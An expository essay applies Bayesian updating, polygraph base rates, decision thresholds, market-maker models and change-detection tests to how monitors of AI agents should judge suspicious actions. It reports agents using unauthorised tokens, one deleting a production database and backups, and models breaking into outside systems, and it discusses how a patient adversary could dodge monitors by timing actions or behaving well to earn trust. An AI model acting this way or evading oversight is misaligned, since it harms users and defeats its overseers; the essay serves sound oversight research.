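# How Monitors of AI Systems Should Update Their Suspicion of a Strategic Adversary

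## What a monitor must judge after a suspicious signal

Software agents built on language models now edit files, run commands and log in to outside services during long tasks with little supervision. A monitor is a person or program that reviews an AI system's actions and can flag, block or escalate them. Nearly all of these actions are routine. When one looks wrong, the monitor has to decide how far to change its view of that action, of what the system does next, and of the system itself. Statistics has a standard method for such questions, but it is harder to apply if the system may be a strategic adversary, an agent that pursues a conflicting goal and chooses its behaviour based on how the monitor watches it, because such an agent has some control over the evidence. A monitor is paranoid if its suspicion, or its response to suspicion, is stronger than the evidence and the consequences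 of error justify, and complacent if either is weaker.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical case from the AI company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. A coding agent hit an authentication error partway through a task. Without asking the user, it began systematically searching environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens, the strings that let a program log in to a service. Nobody had given it those tokens for this task. In April 2026, a coding agent went further at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent hit a credential mismatch, found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete PocketOS's production database and its volume-level backups.

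A monitor that sees such a search must make three separate judgements: whether this action is harmful, whether the system's later actions deserve a higher probability of harm before the monitor has looked at them (a higher prior), and whether the system is a strategic adversary. Finding that the action is harmful does little to establish that the system is an adversary. The PocketOS deletion, for example, destroyed the database but looks like terrible problem-solving.

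### Four causes, one signal

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager, which means it understands the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would approve to achieve it. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads (prompt injection). Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this last cause in practice, though it evaluates every model for it.

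In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and it judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly, but the company found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. "Misaligned" is therefore a broader term than "strategic adversary". *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, uses the term even more broadly. It counts a bad action as misalignment if the system knew that the action violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and as a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm. An overeager agent that knows the user would object is misaligned under that definition,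 even if it has no hidden plan.

The cause hardly matters for the decision to block the action, and Anthropic's defence is the same in all four cases, but the cause matters a great deal for what the monitor should expect next. A mistake about which database is the test copy will probably recur in that session until someone corrects it. A planted instruction endangers every other agent that reads the same page. Overeagerness is a habit of the model and will recur wherever a task gets stuck. A hidden goal, if there is one, probably belongs to every running copy of the model, including copies that have done nothing odd. The remedy also depends on the cause. The Alignment Forum post describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code overseeing it. A simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough if the model was confused, but the developer needs a more robust and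 more expensive safeguard if it meant to subvert oversight.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule for revising a belief is short when the belief is in odds. Odds of 1 to 4 are the same as a probability of 20 percent. The prior is the probability given to a hypothesis before a piece of evidence, the posterior the probability after it, and:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. A ratio of 1 does not change the odds, however alarming the evidence looks.

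The table applies the rule to the credential search, using priors and signal rates made up for illustration. "Nothing wrong" covers cases where, for example, a user keeps tokens in a configuration file and expects the agent to look there.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of such a search | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 97.98% | 0.05% | 16.2% |
| Overeager agent | 1% | 20% | 66.1% |
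| Honest mistake | 1% | 5% | 16.5% |
| Injected instructions | 0.01% | 30% | 1.0% |
| Strategic adversary | 0.01% | 5% | 0.2% |

The search raises the probability that something is wrong from 2 percent to 84 percent, with a likelihood ratio of about 250. It also raises the probability of an adversary from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 600, but only because it makes the innocent explanation so much less likely. The odds of an adversary against overeagerness fall from 1:100 to 1:400, since an agent that is wary of the monitor has some reason to avoid such a conspicuous search. Someone who assumed that an adversary produces this signal more often would get a higher probability, but it would be hard to get a large one while overeagerness explains the same behaviour and is far more common.

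The prior on the adversary is the least certain figure in the table. It is a degree of belief about the model, not a measured share of sessions. The Alignment Forum post goes through ten alarming behaviours, including blackmail and resistance to shutdown, for which closer study found benign explanations or at least weakened the case for a sinister one. The list was assembled to make that point, so it shows that benign explanations are common but not how common. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations across models from six developers, looking for cases in which a model pursues motives of its own, and described the failures it found. Because these simulations were built to provoke the behaviour, they can't show how often it occurs in ordinary use, but they do rule out a prior of zero.

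To learn more about the adversary, a monitor needs evidence that would differ depending on what caused the signal. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes forming hypotheses by reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts), then testing them by changing the environment. In one case, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a small file to a code library, but old errors in the library blocked the commit. In 13 percent of runs, the model found a workaround that broke its instructions. The workarounds became rarer as the investigators reduced the number of old errors, which fits a model that was avoiding effort. They then let the model choose how broad a later review of its work should be. If it had something to hide, it should have picked the narrow review more often after cheating, but it did not. The investigators concluded that the laziness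 was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they acknowledged that the model might have recognised the test or misunderstood it.

A monitor cannot settle the matter from the chain of thought alone. In July 2026, Anthropic said that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it regretted making such a strong claim about the models' beliefs based on what they had written.

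### What a rare target does to a good test

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) has an example that fits monitoring closely. In it, 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, take a lie detector test. The committee assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and thought this was better than real polygraphs could achieve. If examiners set the threshold to catch 80 percent of the spies, 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees fail the test, and 2 spies pass.

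Four terms describe this result. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 10 of 10,000, or 0.1 percent. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the test fails to flag, here 2 of 10, or 20 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the test flags, here 1,598 of 9,990, or 16 percent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here only 8 of 1,606, or 0.5 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by the likelihood ratio of 5 (80 percent over 16 percent) gives posterior odds of about 1 to 200.

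A stricter threshold doesn't help much. In the committee's second version, only 39 loyal employees fail, but so do only 2 of the spies. Precision rises to about 5 percent, and 8 spies keep their jobs. This version classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but passing everyone would classify 99.9 percent correctly. Passing under the more sensitive threshold doesn't completely clear an employee either. It lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,200, which is reassuring only because the chance was already small.

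The chance that a flag is correct depends heavily on the base rate. The National Research Council also considered a somewhat weaker test, set to catch half of the deceivers. Among criminal suspects of whom half are guilty, a person who fails this test has an 81 percent chance of being deceptive. Where 1 person in 1,000 is deceptive, that chance is 0.4 percent. Intrusion alarms in computer security have the same problem. A monitor of AI agents can therefore conclude little from an accurate detector's flag without knowing how rare the target is, and the three judgements have different targets. Overreach may be fairly common in a stream of agent actions while adversaries are very rare or absent, so the same alarm can have decent precision for overreach and almost none for adversaries.

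### What a second flag adds

Suppose everyone who failed the polygraph takes a second test with the same error rates, and suppose the two results are independent once we know whether a person is a spy. A second failure then multiplies the odds of spying by 5 again. About 6.4 spies and 256 loyal employees fail twice, and the probability of spying rises from 0.5 to 2.4 percent. The probability passes 50 percent only after five failures in a row, when it reaches 76 percent. But as the National Research Council points out in its appendix on combining tests, when only those who fail go on to the next test, the detection rates multiply as well as the false positive rates. After five rounds, only about 3 of the 10 spies have failed every test.

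Two polygraph tests of the same person are probably not independent. Fear of being judged deceptive can disturb the same bodily responses that the polygraph measures to detect lying, and a nervous person is likely to be nervous again next week. Suppose that 60 percent of the loyal employees who failed once fail again, compared with 80 percent of the spies who failed once. The second flag's likelihood ratio is then 1.33 instead of 5, and the probability that the employee is a spy rises from 0.5 to only about 0.7 percent. If the second result merely repeats the first, the probability does not change. The relevant likelihood ratio always takes the earlier flag as known. Similarly, when a credential search sets off one alarm for reading secrets and another for unusual file access, the monitor has two alerts about one event.

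Programs that judge text share causes of error too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The effective number of independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. On the main data set r was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same individual quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for any panel whose errors stay positively correlated. Using better models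 may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

Kohli's task was sentence classification, and even people disagree about some of the classifications, so the figure of two votes may not apply to suspicious actions. Checks that share an input also don't necessarily make the same errors. In Anthropic's auto mode, a fast filter flags actions, then a slower stage reasons about the same transcript and clears most of the harmless actions that the filter flagged. Only measurement can show how much a second look helps.

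### When to intervene

A posterior is not yet a decision. Let p be the probability that the action is an attack, C the cost of a needless intervention and H the harm of a missed attack. A monitor that intervenes pays C whenever the action was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. A monitor that lets the action through expects to lose pH. Intervening is the cheaper course when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

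p > C / (C + H)

This version assumes that a needed intervention stops the attack and has no downside. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the threshold for any set of costs and concludes that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card purchase that is most likely legitimate. In its example, refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20, refusing a fraud gains it $20, approving an honest purchase earns 2 percent of the amount, and approving a fraud loses the whole amount. The bank should then refuse a $100 purchase once the chance of fraud passes about 15 percent, and a $10,000 purchase once it passes about 2 percent.

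The same evidence and the same belief can justify one response but not another. Suppose a monitor puts the chance of an attack at 1 percent, and a missed attack would do $100,000 of damage. Ten minutes of a reviewer's time costs $50, so a check is worth making if the chance of an attack is above 0.05 percent. A check that catches only some attacks would prevent less of the damage, but 1 percent is far enough above that threshold that the check is still worth making. Shutting the service down costs $20,000, which raises the threshold to about 17 percent. At 1 percent, a shutdown would cost $19,800 in expectation to save $1,000.

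The National Research Council reached the same conclusion without the formula: if agencies screen with polygraphs, a failed test should trigger a detailed investigation and should not be grounds for action against the employee. Its appendix on decision analysis also noted that a false positive does much less harm when it involves a job applicant rather than an employee with years of specialised skill, so the same score can justify rejecting an applicant but not dismissing an employee. Auto mode depends on a low C. When an action is wrongly blocked, the agent only has to retry, and it usually finds another way. Anthropic remarks that false alarms would be a serious problem if each of them ended the session. The system stops the agent and calls in the user only after three denials in a row or twenty in total.

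The formula is reliable only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 20 percent of the cases a monitor rates at 20 percent turn out to be attacks. A common cause of poor calibration is training a monitor on data in which half the cases are attacks and then using it where attacks are rare. Elkan's correction, in odds form, divides the monitor's odds by the prior odds of an attack in the training data and multiplies the result by the prior odds where the monitor is used. For example, a score of 90 percent from a monitor trained on the balanced data becomes 0.9 percent where 1 case in 1,000 is an attack. The correction is valid only if both attacks and harmless cases look the same in the two settings, and an adversary who knows the monitor may deliberately violate this condition.

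Blocking an action can be right even when the probability that it is an attack is only 1 percent, so most actions in a log of blocks are harmless. If a monitor later treats those blocks as proven attacks, it will raise its prior probability of an attack because of its own caution, and will then block more.

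## How market makers revise a price after one trade

A market maker is a dealer who stands ready to buy or sell a security at posted prices. Some customers trade because they need cash or have savings to invest. Others know something about the security that the dealer doesn't, and a single order rarely reveals which kind of customer placed it. So when a customer sells, the dealer has to decide how much less the security is probably worth and whether to be wary of that customer. A monitor faces the same two questions after a suspicious action, and economists have worked out the dealer's answers in detail.

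### Adverse selection

Adverse selection is the tendency of a better-informed party to act just when acting is bad for the other side. The economist George Akerlof used the used-car market as the standard example in 1970. Suppose half the cars are worth $10,000 and half are "lemons" worth $4,000, and only the owners know which are which. If a buyer offers the average value, $7,000, the owners of good cars won't sell, so the buyer gets a lemon and overpays by $3,000. The buyer should have asked what a car is worth given that its owner will sell it for $7,000.

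Some people extend this reasoning to everyday life. If one restaurant is empty while its neighbours are full, the locals may know something about the food. An empty parking space in a crowded city may be empty because the parking rules are about to change. On this view, anyone who finds such an opportunity should ask why nobody else took it and expect it to be worse than it first looked, though it may still be worth taking. Critics object that these examples lump different cases together. The winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the item most, even if no bidder knows more than another. The last dish left at a party is unpopular because guests have similar tastes, and nobody has deceived anyone. Most ordinary purchases, such as a carton of milk, leave the buyer better off.

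The objection is useful because it guards against unwarranted suspicion. An agent that opens a configuration file because the task calls for it is like the shopper buying milk. A monitor can apply Akerlof's argument only if it has some reason to think that the agent both knows something the monitor doesn't and gains at the monitor's expense.

### A price that allows for informed customers

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, used adverse selection to derive a rule for setting prices. In a simple version of their model, a security is equally likely to turn out to be worth 100 or 0. Customers arrive one at a time, and each buys or sells one unit. A fraction m of them know the value, so they buy if it is 100 and sell if it is 0. The rest don't know the value and are equally likely to buy or sell, for unrelated reasons. The dealer knows m but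 can't tell which customers know the value.

Suppose the next customer sells. If the security is worthless, the customer is informed and sells with probability m, or is uninformed and sells with probability (1 − m)/2, so the total probability of a sale is (1 + m)/2. If the security is worth 100, only uninformed customers sell, so the probability of a sale is (1 − m)/2. The likelihood ratio in favour of "worthless" is therefore (1 + m)/(1 − m). Since the prior odds were even, the probability that the security is worth 100 falls to (1 − m)/2, and the dealer's estimate of its value becomes 50(1 − m). By the same steps, the estimate after a purchase becomes 50(1 + m).

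The dealer should post these two estimates as its prices, buying at a bid of 50(1 − m) and selling at an ask of 50(1 + m). If m = 0.1, the bid is 45. Out of 1,000 first customers, each trading a different security, on average 500 sell, of whom 50 are informed and 450 uninformed. The dealer loses 45 on each informed sale and gains an average of 5 on each uninformed sale, so its losses and gains both total 2,250. A lower bid would earn a profit until a competitor offered more. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an early statement of the principle by an author writing as Bagehot, that a market maker survives only if gains from ordinary customers exceed losses to informed ones.

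| Share informed (m) | Bid | Ask | Estimate after two sales in a row | Estimate after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 55 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 75 | 10 | 0.4 |

One sale moves the dealer's estimate from 50 to 45 if the dealer thinks a tenth of customers are informed, and to 25 if the dealer thinks half are. Likewise, two monitors that see the same credential search can disagree about how bad it is without either making a mistake, if they have good reasons for different views of the agents they watch.

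Before a customer arrives, the dealer works out how it will revise its estimate of the asset's value if the customer buys and if the customer sells. The ask equals the revised estimate after a purchase, so the dealer has no reason to regret the price when a customer buys. A monitor could similarly decide in advance how far each type of alert should move its estimate, which would make it harder to overreact when an alert arrives.

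The possible revisions, weighted by their probabilities, must also average to zero. With m = 0.1, the estimate moves to 45 or 55 with equal probability, so its average is still 50. Glosten and Milgrom prove more generally that transaction prices have no predictable drift. Similarly, an alert can justify more suspicion only if the absence of an alert justifies a little less. If a monitor can predict that it will be more suspicious next week whatever happens, it is either too trusting today or about to overreact.

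When few traders are informed, the price takes longer to reflect what they know. In Glosten and Milgrom's example, doubling the informed share of traders from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the gap between bid and ask, but the price then needs only about a quarter as many trades to reflect nearly all the private information. When the informed share is small, the number of trades needed is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the square of that share, so a market with a tenth of the informed share needs about a hundred times as many trades.

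### Repricing the customer

So far the dealer has known m. Now suppose the dealer thinks there is a 95 percent chance that nobody is informed (m = 0) and a 5 percent chance that half of the customers are (m = 0.5). How should the dealer revise these probabilities after a customer sells?

A single sale is no evidence about whether some customers are informed. If nobody is informed, the probability of a sale is 1/2. If half the customers are informed, it is 3/4 when the security is worthless and 1/4 when it is worth 100, which also averages 1/2, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The market maker's estimate of the security's value still falls from 50 to 48.75, because the seller may have been informed.

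A run of two or more sales is more likely when some customers are informed, because informed customers all trade in the same direction. The probability of n sales in a row is ½(0.75ⁿ + 0.25ⁿ) if half the customers are informed and 0.5ⁿ if none are.

| Sales in a row | Likelihood ratio for informed traders | Probability that they are present | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5% | 50 |
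| 1 | 1 | 5% | 48.75 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 6% | 47.5 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 17% | 41.7 |
| 10 | 29 | 60% | 19.9 |

Reassessing an action and reassessing whoever took it are therefore separate updates, and one can happen without the other. A sale followed by a purchase returns the estimated value to 50, but its likelihood ratio of 0.75 makes it a little less likely that informed traders are present. A monitor may have good reason to block an action without becoming more suspicious of the agent, if a harmless agent would have triggered the same alert just as often as a harmful one. Ten actions that are each too minor to block can justify much more suspicion of the agent if they all push in the same direction.

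The ratio of 29 is correct only if uninformed customers' orders are independent, and they may not be, as with repeated polygraph tests. Ten sales in a row may come from one pension fund selling its holding to pay pensions. Similarly, ten odd actions in an agent's session may come from one broken tool.

### Is there anything to know?

*Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets* (Easley and O'Hara, 1987) models a dealer who doesn't know whether any private news currently exists or whether the customer has it. Customers can also choose their order size. An informed trader would rather trade more at any given price, so a large sale is worse news than a small one.

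A numerical example shows the effect of the extra doubt. The security is again worth 100 or 0. The dealer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that private news exists and that, if it does, half of all trades come from people who know it and place only large orders. Uninformed customers are equally likely to place a large sale, a small sale, a large purchase or a small purchase. After a large sale, the estimated value falls from 50 to 33.3 and the probability that news exists rises from 40 to 50 percent. If the next order is small, it must have come from an uninformed customer, so the probability that news exists falls to 33 percent and the estimated value rises to 38.9.

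A dealer who is certain that news exists but thinks only 20 percent of trades are informed also lowers the estimate to 33.3 after the large sale. But the small order that follows doesn't change this dealer's estimate, because learning that the second customer is uninformed reveals nothing about the first. Easley and O'Hara derive the general result that the price recovers only if the dealer still doubts that there is any news.

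A monitor that is certain the stream contains an adversary is like the second dealer. Harmless actions by other agents can't reduce its suspicion of the one it flagged, because it has already ruled out the possibility that nothing is wrong. If it leaves some probability on that possibility, its suspicion can fall again after a false alarm. In real markets, prices partly recover after block sales (very large ones), as the version with both doubts predicts. However, dealers also lower prices when a block leaves them holding more stock than they want, which may explain part of the pattern.

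A small order is more reassuring when informed traders would probably have placed a large one. In the example, they place large orders as long as these are at least one and a half times the size of small ones. Below that ratio, the better price on small orders leads some of them to trade small, so a small order is weaker evidence that the trader is uninformed. Easley and O'Hara (1992), in *Time and the Process of Security Price Adjustment*, showed that the time between trades should also affect the dealer's prices, since people with news have a reason to trade and a long gap suggests that there is no news.

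### Informed traders who hide

In Glosten and Milgrom's model an informed customer trades one unit and leaves. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, studied a single insider who can choose how much to trade, over a series of auctions, alongside "noise traders" who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. Dealers see only the total order and raise the price by an amount λ for each share of net buying. With a single auction,

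λ = σᵥ / (2σᵤ)

where σᵥ is the standard deviation of the security's value and σᵤ is that of the noise traders' net order.

Suppose σᵥ is $10 and σᵤ is 1,000 shares, so each share of net buying raises the price by half a cent. An insider who knows that the security is worth $10 more than the current price does best by buying 1,000 shares, which raises the price by $5 on average and earns an average profit of $5,000. If σᵤ doubles to 2,000 shares, the insider buys 2,000 shares, the average price increase is still $5, and the average profit doubles. More noise lets the insider trade more without revealing more information through the price.

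When there are many auctions, the insider spreads the purchases across them, and the price gradually comes to reflect the insider's information, nearly all of it by the last auction. The insider gains time and money but can't stay hidden forever, because dealers respond to the accumulated orders. A monitor that judges each action separately and then forgets it lacks this protection. Sequential tests can provide it by adding up small deviations until the sum crosses a threshold.

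For a long time, it was hard to test whether real measures of informed trading work against people who choose when to trade, because researchers didn't know who was informed. Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2015), in *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, used a disclosure rule to identify informed trades. In the period they studied, US investors who acquired more than 5 percent of a company's shares and wanted to influence its management had to file a form, Schedule 13D, within ten days and list their trades over the previous 60 days. The filings show the days on which these activist investors bought. Fos reports that the shares beat the market by about 6 percent from ten days before the filing to one day after it, so the activists plainly knew something valuable. Their private information was usually their own plan, which makes them an unusually close match for an agent with a hidden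 goal.

According to Jadhav's (2016) summary, the sample covered 3,126 filings from 1994 to 2010. On days when the activists bought, they accounted for about a quarter of trading volume, and the shares beat the market by 0.64 percent, whereas they trailed it by 0.04 percent on other days. The standard measures of adverse selection fell on the days the activists bought, although theory predicted they would rise. The measured price impact of trades was about 30 percent lower than average. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 1,725 filings, Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2012) found that a widely used measure, the size of the day's price move divided by the dollar volume, fell by more than 45 percent.

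Collin-Dufresne and Fos offer two explanations. The first is that activists buy when many other people are trading. The second is that they often use limit orders, which wait at a stated price for someone else to accept, whereas the standard measures are based on the assumption that informed traders are in a hurry and take whatever price is posted. In one case from the earlier version of the paper, the investor Carl Icahn's firm bought more than 7 percent of Chesapeake Energy over 18 trading days, and the volume-based measure was 38 percent lower on those days than on the others.

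A formula shows how timing can defeat a sound measure. The probability of informed trading, or PIN, is

PIN = αμ / (αμ + 2ε)

where α is the probability that private news exists, μ is the rate at which informed orders arrive if it does, and ε is the rate of uninformed buying, which equals the rate of uninformed selling. If αμ is 20 orders a day and ε is 40, PIN is 20 percent. If the same informed traders wait for a busier period in which ε is 90, PIN falls to 10 percent. The estimate is correct, since a randomly chosen order really is less likely to be informed. The error is to read a low PIN as a sign that informed traders have left. In the earlier version, PIN was more than 10 percent lower during the 60 days before a filing than in the same weeks a year before.

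The study covers only activists, who can wait weeks for a good day to trade, and Collin-Dufresne and Fos suggest that the measures may work better on information that goes stale quickly. The sample also includes only investors whose stakes passed 5 percent, so it would miss any who gave up because their early buying pushed the price up. The activists did leave traces elsewhere. Prices rose on the days they bought, and Muravyev found in *Informed trading and option prices* that the gap between bid and ask widened in the options market on those days, even as the stock looked easier to trade. A monitor of a patient agent would benefit from at least one source of evidence that the agent did not take into account when choosing when to act.

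### When the market closes

Widening the spread protects the dealer only while uninformed customers accept it. Suppose that uninformed owners of the security worth 100 or 0 refuse to sell for less than 30. If a tenth of customers are informed, the bid is 45 and everyone trades. If half are informed, the dealer needs a bid of 25 to break even, but at that price the uninformed owners leave. Every remaining seller knows that the security is worthless, so the dealer can't offer anything above zero. In this example, that happens once the informed share passes 40 percent.

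Glosten and Milgrom note that such a closure sustains itself. Private information gets into the price through trades, so when trade stops, the dealer stops learning and has no reason to reopen until the insiders leave or the news comes out some other way. A monitor does the equivalent when it refuses all of an AI system's work. This prevents the harm, but it gives up the value of the work and most of the evidence that could show the suspicion to be wrong. A developer that shuts a system down on weak evidence therefore needs another way to learn about it, such as investigating the original incident.

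Glosten and Milgrom's remedy is to let the dealer lose money on some trades and make it back on others. In their model this can leave everyone better off, because each trade reveals information that benefits later customers, and a dealer who must break even on every trade ignores that benefit. The equivalent for a monitor would be to let a suspect system continue with small, reversible tasks, even if each looks slightly not worth doing on its own, because the system's behavior on them is evidence about it. This works less well on a strategic adversary, which may behave perfectly on small tasks to earn larger ones, as in reputation games.

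A market can close even when nobody has private information. Pavan and Tirole (2025), in *Knowing your Lemon before you Dump It*, analysed sellers who can secretly investigate what they own before offering it. In one equilibrium, no seller investigates and no trade happens, although both sides know they would benefit from trading. The buyer expects no offers and would suspect that a seller who made one had investigated the asset and found it poor. The buyer would therefore bid very little, so the seller never makes an offer. Pavan and Tirole also show that some markets can shift abruptly from frequent trade with little scrutiny to rare trade with heavy scrutiny. A monitor that treats every unexpected request for permission as a trick might create a milder version of the no-offer problem if the agents it watches learn to stop asking.

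### Where the comparison breaks down

The dealer's most important advantage, which a monitor of AI systems often lacks, is that the security's value eventually becomes public. After five sales in a row, the dealer in the earlier example put the probability of informed traders at 17 percent. If the security then proves worthless, that probability rises to 29 percent. If the security proves to be worth 100, the probability drops below 0.2 percent. Over many securities, the dealer can also check whether the prices were right on average. A monitor may never find out whether an action it allowed was harmful, especially if the agent wanted to hide the harm, and when it blocks an action it doesn't see what would have happened. Without this feedback, a monitor can stay too suspicious or too trusting for a long time.

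The dealer also earns a spread. Each honest customer pays a little extra, which together covers the dealer's losses to informed customers. A monitor can slow honest work with delays and reviews, but doing so doesn't offset the harm from the attacks it misses. The dealer in these models can lose at most the price of one unit per trade, cares only about the average result and never runs out of money. Deleting a production database is a much larger loss, and a thousand well-handled file edits don't make up for it. A monitor therefore has reason to be stricter than the dealer about rare, irreversible actions, even when its beliefs are the same.

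Customers in the trading model arrive independently and anonymously. A monitor usually knows which AI model it is watching and can keep a record on it, which a dealer facing anonymous orders can't do. But copies of one AI model are far from independent. They would probably share any hidden goal, so the harm from a mistake about that model doesn't average out across sessions. The dealer who was unsure whether m was 0 or 0.5 is therefore a better guide for monitors than the dealer who knew it was 0.1.

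A deeper difficulty is calculating the likelihood ratio at all. Glosten and Milgrom's dealer can do so because an informed trader will obviously buy if the security is worth 100 and sell if it is worth 0. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers, argues that AI may remove this predictability. Under ordinary asymmetric information, one party knows more, but both describe the world in the same terms. Under what he calls asymmetric understanding, an AI may act on a learned representation of the world that its human counterparty can't fully translate or audit. His example is the thirty-seventh move in the second game of the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, which professional commentators at first took for a mistake but which helped AlphaGo win.

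If a monitor can't tell which actions would serve a hidden goal, it can't estimate how likely an AI with that goal would be to take a given action. It may dismiss a deliberate step as a mistake, or treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of a plot. Brunnermeier presents this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and he treats explainability as a matter of degree. The problem is probably less severe for coding agents than for Go programs or trading algorithms, because coding agents act through commands that people designed and can read. A reviewer can see that a command will delete a database without knowing why the agent issued it, so the monitor can still judge the action even when it has little basis for judging the agent's intentions.

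## How to detect a change of regime and when to relax

Unlike the dealer in Glosten and Milgrom's model, who faces the same mix of customers all day, a monitor of AI agents can't count on conditions staying the same. A developer may install a new version of the model, a tool may start to fail, or someone may plant instructions in a web page that the agents read every morning. Each of these is a regime change, a lasting shift in the process that produces the observations. The monitor has to notice the shift quickly without treating every odd action as the start of one, and become less suspicious again once the evidence allows it.

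Detecting a change of regime is a problem that statisticians call quickest change detection. Suppose a detector flags 1 percent of an agent's actions in normal operation and 10 percent after a change. A flag then multiplies the odds that a change has happened by 10. A clean action multiplies them by about 0.91, because 90 percent of actions are clean after a change and 99 percent before it. About 24 clean actions cancel one flag, since 0.91^24 is roughly 0.1.

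### A small chance of change at every step

A monitor could assume that the regime has been the same since the start and simply multiply these ratios together, but it would become complacent. Over 1,000 normal actions, ten of them flagged, its odds of a bad regime would shrink so far that only 31 flags in a row could restore them. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev avoided this in 1963 by assuming that before each action there is a small chance h that the regime changes. In odds form, his rule is:

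new odds = (old odds + h) / (1 − h) × likelihood ratio

After each action, the monitor first allows for a change since the previous action, then applies the evidence from the new one. During a long clean run, the first step raises the odds and the second lowers them, until they settle at about 10h. They can't go lower because a very recent change would not have had time to show. A change just before the last action has only one clean action against it, and a change one action earlier has two. Each possible change contributes h, multiplied by 0.91 for every clean action since, and these contributions add up to about 10h.

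If h is 1 in 10,000, the floor is about 0.1 percent. One flag raises the probability of a change to 1.1 percent, and 24 clean actions then lower it to 0.2 percent. If h is 1 in 1,000, the floor is 1 percent and one flag raises the probability to 10 percent. The results therefore depend heavily on h, which a monitor often has to guess, and psychologists have tested how well people judge it. In any case, the floor keeps a monitor that uses Shiryaev's rule as alert after 10,000 clean actions as it was after 100.

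According to Karunamuni and Zhang's summary in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, Shiryaev also showed that the monitor should raise the alarm as soon as the probability of a change passes a fixed level. If h is right, no other rule has a shorter average delay for the same probability of a false alarm.

### Page's cumulative sum

The statistician E. S. Page had proposed a test in 1954 that doesn't need h at all. It keeps a running total of the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and never lets the total fall below zero:

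new sum = max(old sum + log likelihood ratio, 0)

With natural logarithms, a flag adds 2.30 to the sum and a clean action subtracts 0.095. The test raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. Like Shiryaev's h, the limit at zero prevents a long clean record from producing a negative sum that later flags would first have to cancel.

Before Page, factories used control charts that judged each measurement alone. In the flag example, such a chart could only sound an alarm at every flag, or once per 100 normal actions, or never. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows how much it helps to use earlier measurements too. In its simulation, measurements had a standard deviation of 1, and their average rose from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th measurement. The rise is invisible on a plot of the data, but Page's test with a threshold of 2 detected it 60 measurements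 later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at the 112th measurement.

Suppose the monitor uses a threshold of 6.9. Three flags in a row add up to 6.91, which just reaches it. With one clean action in between, the sum is only 6.81 and the monitor needs a fourth flag. Four flags are enough if a total of no more than 24 clean actions come between them, and five are enough if no more than 48 do. The table shows a run in which ten clean actions separate each flag from the next, close to the rate expected after a change. For Shiryaev's rule, the table uses an h of 1 in 10,000.

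| Latest event | Probability of a change (Shiryaev) | Cumulative sum (Page) |
|---|---|---|
| Long clean run | 0.1% | 0 |
| First flag | 1.1% | 2.3 |
| Ten clean actions | 0.5% | 1.3 |
| Second flag | 4.7% | 3.7 |
| Third flag | 17% | 5.0 |
| Fourth flag | 44% | 6.4 |
| Fifth flag | 75% | 7.7 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the 45th action in this run because the flags arrive too close together for the clean actions between them to offset their effect. No single flag would justify much suspicion.

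### False alarms against delay

A lower threshold detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, limited the average rate of false alarms and looked for the rule with the shortest worst-case delay, where the change comes at the time, and after the observations, that make it slowest to detect. He proved that Page's test is nearly optimal by this standard when false alarms are very rare. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that the test is exactly optimal at any allowed rate of false alarms.

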